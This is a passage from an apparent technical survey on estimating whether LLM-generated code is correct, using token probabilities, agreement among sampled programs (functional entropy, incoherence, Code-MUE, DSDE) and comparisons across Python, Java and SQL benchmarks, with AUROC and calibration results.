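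| Best method taken from natural language, chosen for each model | 0.696 |
| Tests written by the model | 0.752 |
| All three code signals combined | 0.776 |

The entropy rows support the idea of token fragility, although the entropy of the single most uncertain token works only slightly better than the average across tokens. Most of the gain from 0.696 to 0.776 comes from running the code, since the tests alone reach 0.752. In an experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, leaving out the tests cut the combined AUROC from 0.75 to 0.62, while leaving out token entropy lowered it by only 0.002. The combination was the outright best method in only 10 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark.

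Token entropy is attractive mainly because it takes little computation. With Qwen3-14B, it matched the best natural-language method, with an AUROC of 0.728, and took 2.3 seconds per HumanEval problem instead of 7.1. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2, it averaged only 0.588 and did worse than guessing on HumanEval. Token entropy also transferred to C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, with AUROCs between 0.625 and 0.690. Oddly, Qwen3-14B's programs tended to be correct more often when their comments were more uncertain (entropy in the comments alone had an AUROC of 0.375). Dropping the comments still lowered the overall AUROC slightly, from 0.728 to 0.716.

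### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Token scores and P(True) can be used only if the provider returns probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a now-archived guide, describes output that gives the logarithm of each token's probability and up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. This output is enough to compute all five scores in the worked example.

Many newer models do not provide token probabilities. OpenAI's technical reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A post in the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, gives the error message for the GPT-5 series as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained probabilities from both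 models by turning reasoning off, but not when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. According to the reseller EvoLink, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow reasoning to be turned off, which would rule out this workaround for them.

Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The Chinese version of its documentation lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings, so a program that requests probabilities may get no probabilities and no error message.

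Access to token probabilities for Google's models has depended on the model and the interface. Bouchard and colleagues computed token scores for three Gemini 2.5 models, but a user in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* got an error when requesting probabilities from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's own library. A team should test whether the exact model and interface it plans to use return them.

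Open-weight models, which a team can run on its own machines, provide both token probabilities and the activations that probes need. A customer of a closed model without token probabilities can still ask for verbalised confidence, the least dependable of these signals. The customer can also pass the finished program through an open model and use that model's probabilities or activations. Campos and colleagues tested each of their two models only on programs it had written itself, so their results do not show how well this would work.

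## Agreement among several sampled programs

Another way to estimate confidence is to give a model the same task several times and check how closely the resulting programs agree. If ten runs produce programs that all behave the same way, randomness in sampling did not affect their behaviour. If the programs show six different behaviours and the task has only one right answer, at least five of those behaviours are wrong, and the user may receive a program with one of them.

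Agreement among sampled programs is a useful sign of correctness only if wrong programs tend to differ from one another. They often do, because a program can go wrong in many ways, but a model can also repeat one mistake. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied easy problems where at least three of six samples were wrong. Five or more samples shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these cases for one small model and 49% for another.

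Agreement can be measured without token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that don't return them. However, it requires generating several programs instead of one, and some way of comparing them.

### Different text, same behaviour

Suppose a model writes five programs for the close-pair task, which is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The user would receive one of them, the original, and the other four are samples to compare it with.

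| Program | How it works | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sorts the list, then compares neighbours with `<` | Correct |
| Sample 1 | Compares every pair with `<` in two nested loops | Correct |
| Sample 2 | Gets every pair from a library function and compares with `<` | Correct |
| Sample 3 | Same as sample 1, but with `<=` | Wrong when the smallest gap equals the threshold |
| Sample 4 | Same as sample 1, but with `>` | Looks for numbers far apart instead of close together |

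The three correct programs share little text, while samples 1, 3 and 4 are identical except for one comparison sign. Counting exact matches would find five different answers, and measuring word overlap would group sample 1 with the two wrong programs. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with two functions, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. Word overlap and a neural measure of code similarity both rated them nearly the same.

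Two programs agree if they are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every valid input. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so each method below approximates it.

### Semantic entropy

Prose answers can also differ in wording but share a meaning, as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" do. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They used a natural-language inference (NLI) model, which takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers belong to the same group if the model judges that each implies the other.

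Semantic entropy then measures the spread over the groups. If a share $P(C)$ of the answers falls in group $C$, it is

$$H = -\sum_C P(C)\,\ln P(C).$$

It is zero when all the answers are in one group and highest when each has a group to itself.

Bouchard and colleagues tried this on code with a widely used NLI model and eleven programs per task. On more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts, the NLI model put all eleven programs in one group. Entropy is then zero and confidence is at its maximum, whether the code is right or wrong. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58 for 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.74 for the other, Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python.

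The NLI model's output contained some useful information that the grouping step discarded. When the researchers skipped the grouping and averaged the estimated probability that the samples did not contradict the original, AUROC rose to about 0.70 on Python and to between 0.67 and 0.79 on SQL. They suggest that the method does relatively well on SQL because a query reads a little like an English sentence.

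Sharma and David (2025) had already encountered the problem with GPT-3.5 in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the correlation between NLI-based semantic entropy and the share of tests passed was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. A useful uncertainty measure would have a strongly negative correlation.

### Functional entropy

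Functional entropy keeps the formula but replaces the NLI model with an equivalence judge, a language model that reads two programs and answers "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge. The method has four steps:

1. The code-writing model produces the original by greedy decoding and then $m$ samples at temperature 1.0.
2. The original starts the first group and represents it in later comparisons.
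3. The judge compares each sample with the representative of each existing group. The sample joins a group if the judge finds the two equivalent. If it matches none of them, it starts a new group and becomes its representative.
4. The entropy of the group sizes, divided by its largest possible value and subtracted from 1, gives a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln(m+1)}.$$

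Grouping is "greedy" because a program joins the first group that fits, and the judge compares it with only one member of that group. This saves calls to the judge. In the close-pair example, the judge compares samples 1, 2 and 3 only with the original. Sample 3 starts a new group, so sample 4 needs two comparisons. The total is five, while comparing every pair of programs would take ten.

If the judge makes no mistakes, the groups have 3, 1 and 1 members. The entropy is

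$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95.$$

The largest possible entropy for five programs is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, so the confidence is $1 - 0.95/1.61 \approx 0.41$.

Two simpler scores use the same judge. The functional equivalence rate is the share of samples that match the original, here two out of four, or 0.5. The other score, functional sets confidence, uses only the number of groups $G$:

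$$\frac{m+1-G}{m} = \frac{5-3}{4} = 0.5.$$

The three scores respond to different things:

| Group sizes | Where the original is | Entropy-based confidence | Equivalence rate | Group-count score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | In the group of three | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3, 1, 1 | Alone | 0.41 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 1 | In a group of two | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If the original had been the program with `>`, its confidence would still be 0.41, even though none of the samples agrees with it and its equivalence rate would be zero. A team that uses functional entropy could therefore also check that the original belongs to the largest group, or release a program from that group instead. Ren and colleagues tested a similar method, picking from 100 samples the program that agreed most strongly with the rest. On tasks where at least one sample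 was correct, the chosen program was often right more than 80% of the time.

In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, weighting each program by its token probability instead of counting all programs equally did not help. It lowered AUROC from 0.859 to 0.789 with GPT-4o-mini on Python, and it did not produce the best score for any model or language.

### How far to trust the equivalence judge

Bouchard and colleagues gave the judge a looser definition of equivalence for Python and Java than for SQL. Under the Python and Java definition, programs with "minor variations in edge case handling" are equivalent, even though many bugs occur in edge cases. The judge could therefore reasonably put the program with `<=` in the same group as the correct ones. The groups would then have 4 and 1 members, and the confidence would rise from 0.41 to 0.69.

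The SQL prompt requires identical results on every valid database. It gives two conflicting rules for row order, first that order matters only if both queries specify it, and later that it matters if either does.

A judge can err by merging programs that behave differently or by splitting programs that behave the same. To look for wrong merges, the researchers ran the programs in each group of two or more and checked whether the results matched. They did this for the model with the highest base accuracy on each benchmark and the one with the lowest:

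| | Groups with matching results | Equivalent programs wrongly split |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| SQL, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The Python check compared actual outputs on 444 problems, after leaving out cases with runtime errors. Including those cases lowered the figures to 94.7% and 93.5%. The SQL check was weaker because it compared only whether each query passed or failed, so two failing queries counted as a match even if they returned different wrong results. GPT-4o-mini got 79% of the SQL problems wrong, so its 93.1% may include many such pairs. The researchers did not check Java because it used the same judge and prompt as Python.

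To measure wrong splits, the researchers took Python programs with identical test outputs and counted those that the judge had placed outside the largest shared group. For SQL, they treated all the correct queries for a problem as equivalent. The resulting rates are probably too high, since two programs can agree on every test and still differ on some other input. The researchers attribute the high SQL rates to the many ways of writing the same query. The strict prompt may also contribute, because a judge that follows it should separate two queries if they could return different results on some database.

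Splitting equivalent queries makes the score too low rather than too high, so Bouchard and colleagues regard it as the less serious error. The AUROC on SQL was still fairly good. But a correct query that the judge separates from its equivalents may fall below the release threshold and take up a reviewer's time.

The judge is also somewhat inconsistent. The researchers rescored 100 problems ten times with the samples in a different order each time, and AUROC typically varied by two to four percentage points. Order can affect greedy grouping but not the equivalence rate, which compares each sample only with the original. For GPT-4o-mini's SQL queries, the AUROC of the equivalence rate still ranged from 0.74 to 0.80, so the judge's answers about the same pairs must have varied. Changing the judge had a similar effect. A smaller Gemini model kept AUROC within 0.02 of the original results, while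 GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.07.

### How many samples, and at what price

Bouchard and colleagues varied the number of samples from one to ten. On Python, AUROC rose steeply up to four samples and then levelled off. With five samples, it was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the ten-sample result in most settings, so they recommend five. Using five instead of ten also reduces the maximum number of judge calls per task from 55 to 15. For SQL, however, the equivalence rate was still improving at ten samples for some models.

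The researchers also estimated the average cost per task in US dollars. The range for judging runs from the case where every sample matches the original to the case where no two programs match:

| Model and language | One program | Ten more samples | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SQL | 0.041 | 0.406 | 0.003–0.016 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, Python | 0.009 | 0.073 | 0.005–0.025 |
| GPT-4o, Python | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.002–0.010 |
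| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Python | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009–0.050 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.002–0.009 |

With an expensive model, nearly all the extra cost comes from sampling. Checking 1,000 SQL queries from GPT-4o costs about $406 for sampling and at most $16 for judging. With a cheap model, judging can cost more than sampling, although Bouchard and colleagues describe its cost as modest. Sampling Python programs from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite costs half a cent per task, and judging them costs between one and five cents.

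### Comparing programs by running them

Programs, unlike sentences, can run, so a computer can compare their behaviour directly. The comparison checks only whether two programs give the same result, so it doesn't need the correct output that a test requires. It still needs a sandbox and any libraries or data the programs use.

The programs in the close-pair example can be compared on ten inputs, each containing two numbers and a threshold. In one input, such as `[1.0, 1.5]` with a threshold of 0.5, the gap exactly equals the threshold. The program with `<=` differs from the original only on that input, and the program with `>` differs on the other nine. These ten inputs are enough to sort the programs into the groups of 3, 1 and 1.

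They would miss other faults. The earlier neighbour-only function gives the right answer for any list of two numbers, so it would end up in the same group as the correct programs. Running programs on a few inputs can show that they differ, but not that they are equivalent.

**Symbolic equivalence.** To avoid depending on particular inputs, Sharma and David used CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool that replaces input values with unknowns and records the conditions that lead to each result. For example, given a list of two numbers $x$ and $y$ and a threshold $t$, one program returns `True` when $|x-y| < t$ and the other when $|x-y| \le t$. A solver then searches for values that satisfy only one of the conditions and finds $|x-y| = t$.

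Loops and long inputs create too many paths to explore in full, so the researchers limited CrossHair's search to ten seconds per pair of programs. If it found no difference in that time, they put the two programs in the same group. Errors from this rule therefore group programs that behave differently, whereas the equivalence judge's errors more often separate programs that behave the same.

When five GPT-3.5 programs were sampled for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and weighted by token probability, the correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed was −0.56. It was −0.51 when every program counted equally, so here too token probabilities added little. For CodeGen, an older and weaker model, the two correlations were only −0.24 and −0.31.

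Unlike ordinary entropy, their formula adds up $-\log P(C)$ without multiplying each term by $P(C)$, which gives very rare groups a great deal of influence. In one of their examples, three groups have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. With base-10 logarithms, ordinary entropy is about 0.002, or almost no uncertainty, while their formula gives 7.4.

**Incoherence.** Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, defined a measure with a mathematical guarantee. A model's incoherence on a task, $I$, is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. Its error, $E$, is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output. If two programs disagree and the task has one correct output for each input, at least one of them must be wrong. The chance that at least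 one is wrong is no more than the sum of the chances for each, so

$$I \le 2E.$$

The error is therefore at least half the incoherence, and this minimum can be calculated without knowing the right answers. In the example, two programs drawn at random from the five (possibly the same one twice) differ on a random input with probability 0.32, so the error is at least 0.16. The actual error is 0.20, because the program with `<=` fails on one input in ten, the one with `>` fails on nine in ten, and the other three never fail.

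Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models with ten programs per task. Among tasks where the model made errors, incoherence was above zero on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Raising the number of programs to 50 increased detection by eight percentage points. They report no false positives, as the inequality implies, but a "positive" here means that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. A task can therefore be correctly flagged even when the program the user would receive is correct, as in the example, where only some of the five programs are faulty.

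Zero incoherence doesn't guarantee zero error, because all the samples may share a fault. Even showing that incoherence is low takes many samples. The researchers' formula requires 59 comparisons without a disagreement to show with 95% confidence that incoherence is below 5%, and each comparison needs two new programs and a new input. In practice, the researchers reused a fixed set of programs.

**Code-MUE.** Ren and colleagues measure partial agreement by recording the share of inputs on which each pair of programs behaves the same. They run each program on up to 20 inputs. About half are boundary values, such as zero or an empty list, and the rest are typical examples written by a language model. Two programs that raise the same type of error count as agreeing, but two that run out of time do not.

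These shares form a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each of the $N$ programs. Dividing it by $N$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ add up to 1 and act much like the relative sizes of groups. The uncertainty is their entropy, again divided by its largest possible value:

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k.$$

If programs in different groups never agreed on any input, the eigenvalues in the example would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the uncertainty would be 0.59. This matches the functional-entropy confidence of 0.41 (1 − 0.59). But the program with `<=` agrees with the correct ones on nine inputs out of ten, so the uncertainty is only 0.39.

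Code-MUE's rule for timeouts can give programs with correct logic a low confidence score. One HumanEval task asks how many $n$-digit numbers start or end with 1. A model's samples checked every number in turn, which gives the right count but takes too long when $n$ is large. All the samples timed out, so Code-MUE treated them as disagreeing. The low score seems fair, because the programs are too slow to use for large $n$.

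Ren and colleagues report that their score had a higher AUROC than the other methods they tested in 26 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Their figures aren't comparable with the others in this section because they measure how well the score predicts whether any of 100 samples is correct, so a task with one correct program and 99 wrong ones counts as solved. AUROC rose from 0.64 with five samples to 0.77 with 25 and 0.78 with 100, a larger effect than in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. Generating 100 programs took about 52 seconds per task, while running them took less than a tenth of a second.

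### Measuring how much programs disagree

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also count partial disagreement, but they measure it from the program that the user would receive. They group programs with identical outputs on a shared set of inputs. The distance $d_i$ between the original's group and group $i$ is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. If group $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the programs, dominant semantic distance entropy (DSDE) is

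$$\mathrm{DSDE} = \sum_i p_i\,d_i,$$

where the sum covers every group except the original's. Higher values mean more uncertainty. When a program crashes, the formula uses fixed costs. A crash against a normal output counts as 1, two different errors as 0.8 and two errors of the same type as 0.6.

In the close-pair example, the two small groups each contain a fifth of the programs and differ from the original on one and nine of the ten inputs. DSDE is therefore

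$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.20.$$

It would be 0.04 if both groups differed on only one input, and 0.36 if both differed on nine. Functional entropy would be 0.95 in all three cases.

He and colleagues sampled ten programs per task at temperature 0.6 and ran them on ten inputs. On LiveCodeBench, DSDE's AUROC was 0.84 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 solved 83% of the problems, so the score doesn't work only for weak models. On the easy problems alone, the AUROC for Opus 4.5 was 0.48, but the model solved 95% of those, which left few failures to rank.

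The advantage over other methods is harder to judge. He and colleagues also tested semantic entropy with a language model as the judge, which is close to functional entropy. Two of their models also appear in Bouchard and colleagues' study, on the same benchmark:

| AUROC on LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| DSDE, He and colleagues | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| Entropy with a judge, He and colleagues | 0.607 | 0.639 |
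| Functional entropy, Bouchard and colleagues | 0.859 | 0.857 |

Entropy with a judge is far behind DSDE by one study's figure and slightly ahead by the other's. Neither paper explains why the figures differ. The studies used different sampling temperatures, and they may also have used different judges or judge prompts. There is no good reason to call either method better until someone runs both on the same programs.

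Incoherence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.69 in He and colleagues' tests, while their second measure, SDE, which adds up the distances between all pairs of groups, reached 0.79 to 0.83. But if no program crashes, incoherence as Valentin and colleagues define it is exactly twice SDE, and doubling every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The difference must come from something other than the basic formula, such as how crashes were treated, which inputs were chosen or how He and colleagues ran the older incoherence method.

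Distance may also contribute less than running the programs does. In a test of different time limits with GPT-4o-mini, He and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.824 for what appears to be ordinary entropy over the same groups, compared with 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE. Adding distances made almost no difference, and measuring them from the original added about 0.02. Measuring from the original can lower the AUROC when the original is not typical of the model's answers. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.769, slightly below SDE's 0.778.

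By default, DSDE randomly alters the benchmark's own test inputs, a technique called fuzzing. Someone who asks a model for new code usually has no such inputs, so the researchers also generated inputs from scratch, using only the data types the function accepts and hints in the task description. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered DSDE's AUROC from 0.844 to 0.787 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.752 to 0.711 on MBPP. The lower figures are a better guide to what a team could expect in practice. With supplied test inputs, DSDE also worked on the Python, Java and C++ versions of HumanEval-X.

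**Tasks with several right answers.** The AUROC of DSDE fell to 0.67 on BigCodeBench. Many of the benchmark's tasks involve files, random numbers or other effects outside the function, and often allow a range of correct outputs. Comparing outputs can therefore put two correct programs in separate groups, so He and colleagues instead grouped programs by which conditions in the task description they satisfied. The result of 0.67 already includes this change. The guarantee for incoherence also fails on such tasks, because two programs can disagree and both be correct.

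**Running time.** With GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, DSDE took about 5.7 seconds per task, including 3 seconds for sampling and nearly all the rest for running the programs. Entropy with a judge took about 13 seconds, including 10 for the judge, and incoherence took about 27 seconds because it used 1,000 inputs. On a subset of 50 tasks, DSDE's AUROC stayed roughly the same from ten inputs to 1,000. With only three programs and three inputs, DSDE took about 2 seconds per task and still had an AUROC of 0.783.

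## How well errors are detected in Python, Java and SQL

Bouchard and colleagues found in May 2026 that confidence scores separated correct programs from wrong ones much better in Python than in Java or SQL. But each language was tested on its own set of problems, so the gap may come from the problems and their tests rather than from the languages.

### Results by language

The study tested twelve scores on programs from five models. The tasks were 1,055 contest problems in Python (LiveCodeBench), 386 short introductory exercises in Java (the MBPP part of MultiPL-E) and 270 database questions in SQL (LiveSQLBench). Base accuracy varied widely:

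| Model | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The Java results are odd. Gemini-2.5-Pro's solve rate on the Python problems was 40 percentage points higher than GPT-4o-mini's, but its rate on the Java exercises, which are meant for beginners, was slightly lower.

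Averaged over the five models, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.853 | 0.668 | 0.726 |
| CodeBLEU similarity | 0.783 | 0.672 | – |
| Embedding similarity | 0.755 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| P(True) | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.641 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
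| Minimum token probability | 0.752 | 0.641 | 0.644 |
| Average token negentropy | 0.717 | 0.584 | 0.615 |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| Probability margin | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.596 |

The two similarity scores compare the sampled programs as text. CodeBLEU measures how similar two programs are in wording, syntax and data flow, and does not support SQL. Embedding similarity compares lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent each program. The twelfth score, functional sets confidence, was within 0.003 of functional entropy on average in every language.

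Scores that use the equivalence judge ranked programs best for all five models on Python, but for only three of the five on Java and three on SQL. On Java, functional entropy was barely ahead of CodeBLEU on average, so calling the judge improved the ranking very little. On SQL, P(True) did better with GPT-4o (0.818 versus 0.778 for the best judge-based score). The AUROC of functional entropy also varied more by model on SQL, from 0.67 with Gemini-2.5-Flash to 0.84 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 on Python and 0.63 to 0.70 on Java.

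These gaps strongly affect how much code a team can accept and how much of that code is wrong. Suppose a team uses Gemini-2.5-Pro and sets a threshold on functional entropy that stops 90% of the wrong programs. If the scores follow the normal curves assumed earlier, the team would accept about 49% of the Python programs, and 2% of those would be wrong. It would accept 18% of the Java programs, with 27% of those wrong, and 22% of the SQL queries, with 25% of those wrong. Lower base accuracy and lower AUROC both contribute to the high error rates on Java and SQL.

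### Calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) also differed by language. The averages below cover the same five models, without any rescaling:

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| CodeBLEU similarity | 0.23 | 0.12 | – |
| P(True) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
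| Average token negentropy | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Some of these differences have little to do with the language. When a score is too high in every bin, ECE equals the average score minus base accuracy, so adding ECE and base accuracy gives the average score. For average token negentropy, that is about 0.95 on Python and 0.97 on both Java and SQL. A score that is always close to 0.96 has a low ECE if the model is nearly always right and a high one if it is usually wrong. The ECE was 0.05 with Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python and 0.75 with GPT-4o-mini on SQL.

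Minimum token negentropy, by contrast, tends to be low even for correct programs, because most programs contain at least one uncertain token. These low scores were fairly close to the actual success rate on Java, where about half the programs failed, but they gave an ECE of 0.54 on Python, where Gemini-2.5-Pro was right nine times in ten.

The Brier skill score, which compares a confidence score with always predicting the base accuracy, is a fairer measure. It can be calculated from the study's Brier scores and base accuracies. For functional entropy on Python, it was between 0.19 and 0.39 for four models but about −0.27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose confidence scores were mostly too low. On SQL it ranged from about −0.05 to 0.22. On Java it ranged from −0.14 to 0.01, and none of the twelve confidence scores had a skill score above 0.08 with any model. Before rescaling, the Java confidence scores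 were therefore almost useless as probabilities, even those with a low ECE.

### Do the proposed explanations fit?

Bouchard and colleagues suggest a cause for each language's results. Models have more Python in their training data, and Python solutions vary more, which may help every kind of score detect errors. Java programs contain a lot of boilerplate, such as class declarations and type annotations, so sampled programs may differ less from one another. SQL's constrained syntax may give tokens a high probability whether or not the query is right. The researchers' own tables only partly support these hypotheses.

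They call SQL the hardest language for token-based scores and place Java between SQL and Python. But all five token-based scores averaged 0.004 to 0.031 lower on Java than on SQL. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the only model for which all five were lower on SQL. For GPT-4o-mini, all five were 0.06 to 0.14 higher on SQL. Token confidence was not noticeably higher in SQL either, since average token negentropy was about 0.97 in both languages. Constrained syntax may make SQL tokens predictable, but Java tokens seem just as predictable.

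Other evidence also suggests that Java is predictable. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranked programming languages by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Across 18 models, Java was among the languages with the lowest perplexity, along with Go, C# and PHP. Python was near the middle, ranking eighth to tenth for every model. This is consistent with the idea that boilerplate raises token probabilities, which could make errors harder to detect with scores that average over a whole program. Boilerplate doesn't explain why scores that compare behaviour also did worse on Java.

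Boilerplate is a weak explanation for those scores, because an equivalence judge is supposed to ignore class declarations and compare only what the programs do. The judge found fewer groups per task on Java than on Python or SQL, but the Java exercises are also short, which leaves less room for programs to behave differently. A Java program from Gemini-2.5-Pro cost about a ninth as much to generate as a Python one.

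P(True) is computed by asking the model about one program, without using samples, so a lack of variety among samples cannot affect it. Yet all twelve scores fell between Python and Java, and P(True) fell the most, from an AUROC of 0.798 to 0.604. Measured as AUROC above the 0.5 expected from guessing, each score's advantage on Java was between 35% and 61% of its advantage on Python, with an average of 48%. Because every kind of score weakened by roughly half, the cause is more likely to lie in the tasks or the tests than in the variety of the samples.

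### The language or the benchmark

The clearest way to separate the two is to give a model the same problems in several languages. He and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini and HumanEval-X, which has 164 problems in each language. They used DSDE, the score that runs sampled programs and measures how far their outputs differ from the original's:

| Inputs for running the programs | Python | Java | C++ |
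|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from the benchmark's tests | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.804 |
| Generated without those tests | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.723 |

With inputs from the benchmark, Python and Java were almost equal and C++ was highest. Without them, Python was lowest. Neither row shows a gap between Python and Java close to the 0.18 in the three-language study, or suggests that Python's larger share of training data helps.

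This is still only one model, and DSDE is a different method from functional entropy. DSDE runs the programs, so it cannot show whether boilerplate harms token-based scores or whether an equivalence judge makes more mistakes on Java. Bouchard and colleagues did not check their judge on Java, and they instructed it to overlook minor differences in edge cases. Those differences may determine whether a short exercise passes. HumanEval-X also has no SQL, and a database query has no direct counterpart in a set of Python functions.

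Base accuracy points to the benchmark too. If Gemini-2.5-Pro's drop from 91% to 53% came from weak Java skills, strong models should also do much worse when they solve contest problems in Java. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, tested this by having 24 models solve LiveCodeBench problems in twelve languages. On problems from February to May 2025, the strongest models did equally well in Python and Java:

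| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3% | 36.7% |

Only the small model in this table, Qwen3-8B, was clearly worse in Java. Even strong models had larger drops in some other languages. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, solved 54% of the problems in Scala.

Pass rates on MBPP are also low in Python. In tests by Ren and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite solved 90% of HumanEval in Python, but only 50% of 200 MBPP problems in Python and 48% in the Java version. From HumanEval to MBPP in Python, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 94% to 58%, while the weaker Mistral-7B fell only from 37% to 31%. The strong models therefore lose most of their lead on MBPP in either language.

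The choice of benchmark also changes AUROC when the language and the model stay the same. In this table, all the programs are in Python:

| Score and model | Contest-style problems | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSDE, GPT-4o-mini | 0.844 | 0.757 | 0.752 |
| Similarity of sampled programs, Qwen3-14B | 0.776 | 0.741 | 0.648 |
| Entropy of the five most uncertain tokens, Qwen3-14B | 0.813 | 0.729 | 0.570 |

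The first row comes from He and colleagues, who used LiveCodeBench for the contest problems. The other two come from *Code Is More Than Text*, which used the introductory part of APPS. AUROC was lowest on MBPP in all three rows. For token entropy, it was 0.24 lower on MBPP than on contest problems, a larger drop than the one from Python to Java for any score in the three-language study.

Part of the reason may be the range of difficulty. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard problems, so a score can earn a high AUROC partly by being lower on the hard ones, as happens with probes. The effect shows up when He and colleagues split the benchmark by difficulty:

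| AUROC of DSDE | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.829 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.737 |

The averages across the three difficulty levels are 0.79 and 0.74, which is 0.05 to 0.07 below the figures for the whole benchmark. MBPP consists of introductory exercises, so mixed difficulty raises scores on it much less. If functional entropy benefits from mixed difficulty as much as DSDE does, that benefit would account for about a third of the gap between Python and Java.

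### Errors in the labels

Weak or mistaken tests can make a good confidence score look worse than it is. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.85, but 40% of the programs that failed their tests were in fact correct. In 60% of the pairs that AUROC compares, a correct program then meets a wrong one, and the correct one ranks higher 85% of the time. In the other 40%, both programs are correct, and the one that passed ranks higher only half the time. The measured AUROC is

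$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.71.$$

Tests can also err in the other direction and pass wrong programs. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of failed programs that are actually correct and $\delta$ the share of passed programs that are actually wrong, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - \varepsilon - \delta)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

The formula assumes that correct programs get the same range of scores whether or not they are mislabelled, and that the same is true of wrong programs. Under this assumption, mislabelling shrinks every score's advantage over guessing by the same factor, which is roughly what happened between Python and Java. For mislabelling to explain the whole drop in functional entropy's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.67, about half of the Java programs marked as failed would have to be correct. If the true AUROC on uniformly easy exercises is closer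 to 0.80, the share would be about 42%.

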